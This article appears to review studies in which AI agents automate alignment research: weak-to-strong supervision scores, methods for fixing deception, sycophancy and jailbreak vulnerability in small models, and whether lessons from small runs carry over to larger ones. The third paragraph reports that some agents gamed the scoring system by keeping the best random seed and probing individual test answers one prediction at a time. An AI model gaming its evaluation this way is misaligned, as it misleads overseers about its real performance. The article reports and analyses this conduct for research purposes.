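Suppose the teacher picks the better of two chat answers 60% of the time, and a student trained on correct labels does so 80% of the time. If a student trained only on the teacher's labels reaches 70%, its PGR is 0.5.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

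Some of that may not reflect better methods. The agents could submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a practice set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries, but recommends testing agents' ideas on entirely new data.

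The agents' methods had mixed results on maths and code. Their best method scored 0.94 on a set of maths problems and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. Another leading method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student model's judgments before training, which were much less accurate on code.

One of the agents' ideas was then tried on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and its data on which answers people find more helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

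Anthropic's two accounts differ on which idea it tried on Sonnet 4. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the summary for general readers, calls it the agents' most effective method. The technical report calls it one of the top-performing ideas and identifies it as the "EM posterior" method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. Another method scored 0.93, and the best result was 0.97. The technical report is the better guide because it names the method, and the summary is wrong. Anthropic says it tried only one idea on Sonnet 4, so the agents' best method remains untested there.

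### Why the idea did nothing for Sonnet 4

The EM posterior method corrects the teacher's labels using the strong model's predictions. It first prompts the untrained strong model to pick the better of two answers, using several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly the model favors each answer. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples and uses these error rates to combine the teacher's labels with the strong model's predictions. Finally, it trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the process twice, using the student's improved predictions.

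A simplified calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose the teacher prefers answer A and is right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives answer B an 80% chance of being better, the odds in favour of B are

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.7

or about 63%, so the method changes the label to B. If the strong model gives B only a 52% chance, the odds fall to about 0.46, or 32%, and the teacher's label stands. When the strong model has only weak leanings, the method changes few labels, and the student learns roughly what it would have learned from the teacher alone.

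That matches Wen, Qiu and colleagues' explanation. On production data, the base model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge by asking only for a one-token choice between A and B. Letting the model reason before it chose might have produced stronger preferences, but they did not try this.

The Sonnet 4 trial is poor evidence that model size was the obstacle, because the model, the data, the training system and possibly the difficulty of the comparisons all changed together. If the explanation is right, a researcher could have predicted the problem before training by checking how strong the model's leanings were on the new data. An agent could learn to make this check from small experiments, but it would have to record the condition that made each method work along with the method's score.

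### Methods that held on models up to 4.7 times larger

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported better results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten problems in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters by training the models further. The problems included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method used about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

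The agents had to do well on three to five benchmarks at once. Each benchmark score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, and no improvement on one benchmark makes the overall score zero. The agents therefore gained little from a trick that worked on only one benchmark. In a separate trial where the agents optimized a single benchmark, their methods did not generalize.

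For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved scores on a benchmark they had never seen. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then used the chosen methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had used, and the gains held. At both sizes, the trained models also did better than the originals on almost every problem in conversations with an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. This test is the more trustworthy one because the researchers had not used the auditor's scores to choose the methods.

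The effect therefore had the same sign on the larger models, even though the agents knew nothing about those models. Two features of the methods may have helped. About three-quarters of them used training examples that the target model wrote itself, so running the method on a larger model would produce new examples suited to it. The agents also mostly refined well-known techniques, and other researchers may already have discarded versions that work on only one model. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already in the literature.

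The evidence on side effects is weaker. A check prevented the agents from submitting methods that clearly damaged general ability, but it could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 points on some tests. On five of the ten problems, the score for following instructions fell by 9.5 to 12 points without failing the check. The 4.7-fold increase in model size is also small. With the same amount of text, it raises fine-tuning compute by a factor of about 4.7, which is a smaller step than going from 12 to 24 layers in nanochat.

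### Searching on the large model itself

Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix all ten problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is not a transfer from small models to a frontier one, though it can be mistaken for one.

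Sonnet 5 ran these tests on the Opus 4.8 checkpoint, so nothing had to transfer from a smaller model. The researchers let it change only the training data, not the method, and scored it with the same kind of audit it was trying to improve. Agents also succeeded in two other trials, where they worked directly on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters for a week each.

These results suggest that agents may not need small stand-ins for some kinds of post-training research. A fine-tuning experiment with a few thousand examples uses little compute even on a very large model, so a company can run dozens of them. But fifty pretraining runs the size of Grok 4's would cost about $25 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. An agent outside the company has no access to the large model for either kind of experiment.

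### Ideas that agents abandon too early

Most of these studies show which ideas worked. Agents also learn from failures, and they may draw the wrong lesson when an idea fails on a small model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that ideas involving reinforcement learning and in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt) mostly failed on their small models, which were not capable enough. They think these ideas might work on stronger models. A method that relies on a strong model's untrained judgment may also fail on a weak one.

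Agents should in principle be able to tell a bad idea from a bad test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues contrast them with evolutionary search, which uses only the final score. If a run fails because its gradients explode, an agent can find the problem in the training logs, lower the learning rate and try again. In practice, agents don't always do this. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents managed all the engineering but dropped good ideas because of poor evidence from small tests, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

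Running more agents doesn't necessarily fix this, because they tend to pursue similar ideas. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents no starting directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as training a model on its own outputs. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point kept their ideas more diverse and led to better results. When agents share findings, one agent's badly tuned test can lead the others to drop an idea. Chen, Wen and Kirchner still found that sharing helped overall. Their agents' score on sycophancy was about six points lower without the shared forum, though the researchers ran each version only once.

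Agents keep much better records of failure than people do, because their logs include every dead end. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest training future agents on these logs, which would address the shortage of published negative results, but only for models of the size the agents studied. If a log records that reinforcement learning failed but omits the model's size and its success rate before training, a later agent trained on it could learn to avoid a method that frontier models depend on.

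### What an agent could keep from cheap runs

The table sorts lessons an agent might draw from runs lasting a few minutes to a few hours. Its judgments combine evidence from agents with re-tests and scaling studies done by people.

| Lesson from small runs | Keep or re-test? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation gives the same result with less arithmetic or memory | Keep, but time it on the large run's hardware | The saving follows from the mathematics |
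| The code has a bug or leaves something out | Keep the fix | Most such errors matter at every size |
| A change does severe damage after a fair search for settings, at several sizes | Keep for now | Large losses at 1.2 billion parameters were still losses at 3 billion |
| A change helps by much more than the noise, at several sizes | Keep the sign and re-test the amount | Gains often grow or shrink with size |
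| One of two similar improvements is slightly better | Re-test | The order is mostly noise in small models |
| A particular learning rate, batch size or schedule is best | Convert with a scaling rule, then re-test | The best values depend on width, depth and run length |
| Training is stable | Re-test, and look for the stability limit | Failures can appear only in larger or longer runs |
| An idea fails on a model too weak for the task | Discard the lesson | The test had no signal |

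Small experiments can show an agent which hyperparameters need retuning at a larger scale. Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned each optimizer in several settings and looked for hyperparameter values that stayed close to the best in all of them. For Muon, only the learning rate had to change with model size and the amount of data. For AdamW, the warm-up, weight decay and batch size also had to change. They fitted a formula to the best AdamW values from 12 small settings and used it to choose values for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The resulting loss was within 0.003 of the best they found by searching at that size. An agent could safely reuse the list of hyperparameters that don't need retuning and a formula of this kind, at least over a similar range.

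The best optimizer also depends on the agent's hardware. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars, a variant of AdamW that averages out noise in the gradients, while another group found the opposite. Wen's group attributes most of the disagreement to batch size. The other group tuned its models most heavily with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, which suit a handful of GPUs, while Wen's group used batches of at least 400,000. An agent with one GPU would naturally use small batches. It could correctly conclude that Mars is better on its own machine but wrongly assume the same for a cluster with thousands of chips.

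Stopping runs early to save time can also make comparisons misleading. In Wen, Hall and colleagues' tests, the loss curves of different optimizers crossed several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of training. They recommend comparing only finished runs. An agent with five minutes should therefore plan a complete five-minute run, including the final decrease in the learning rate, instead of stopping a five-hour run after five minutes.

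Measuring a trend across model sizes is more informative than testing at one size, but an agent would have to treat the trend as a prediction to check. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that Muon was up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. They fitted a scaling law to 16 runs, and it predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the standard amount of data. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* later found Muon still ahead on larger models. Its tests don't check the prediction exactly, because they used a different model design and batches of up to 100 million tokens, which favour Muon. But an agent that trusted the fitted trend would have dropped an optimizer that Moonshot AI had already used to train a trillion-parameter model.
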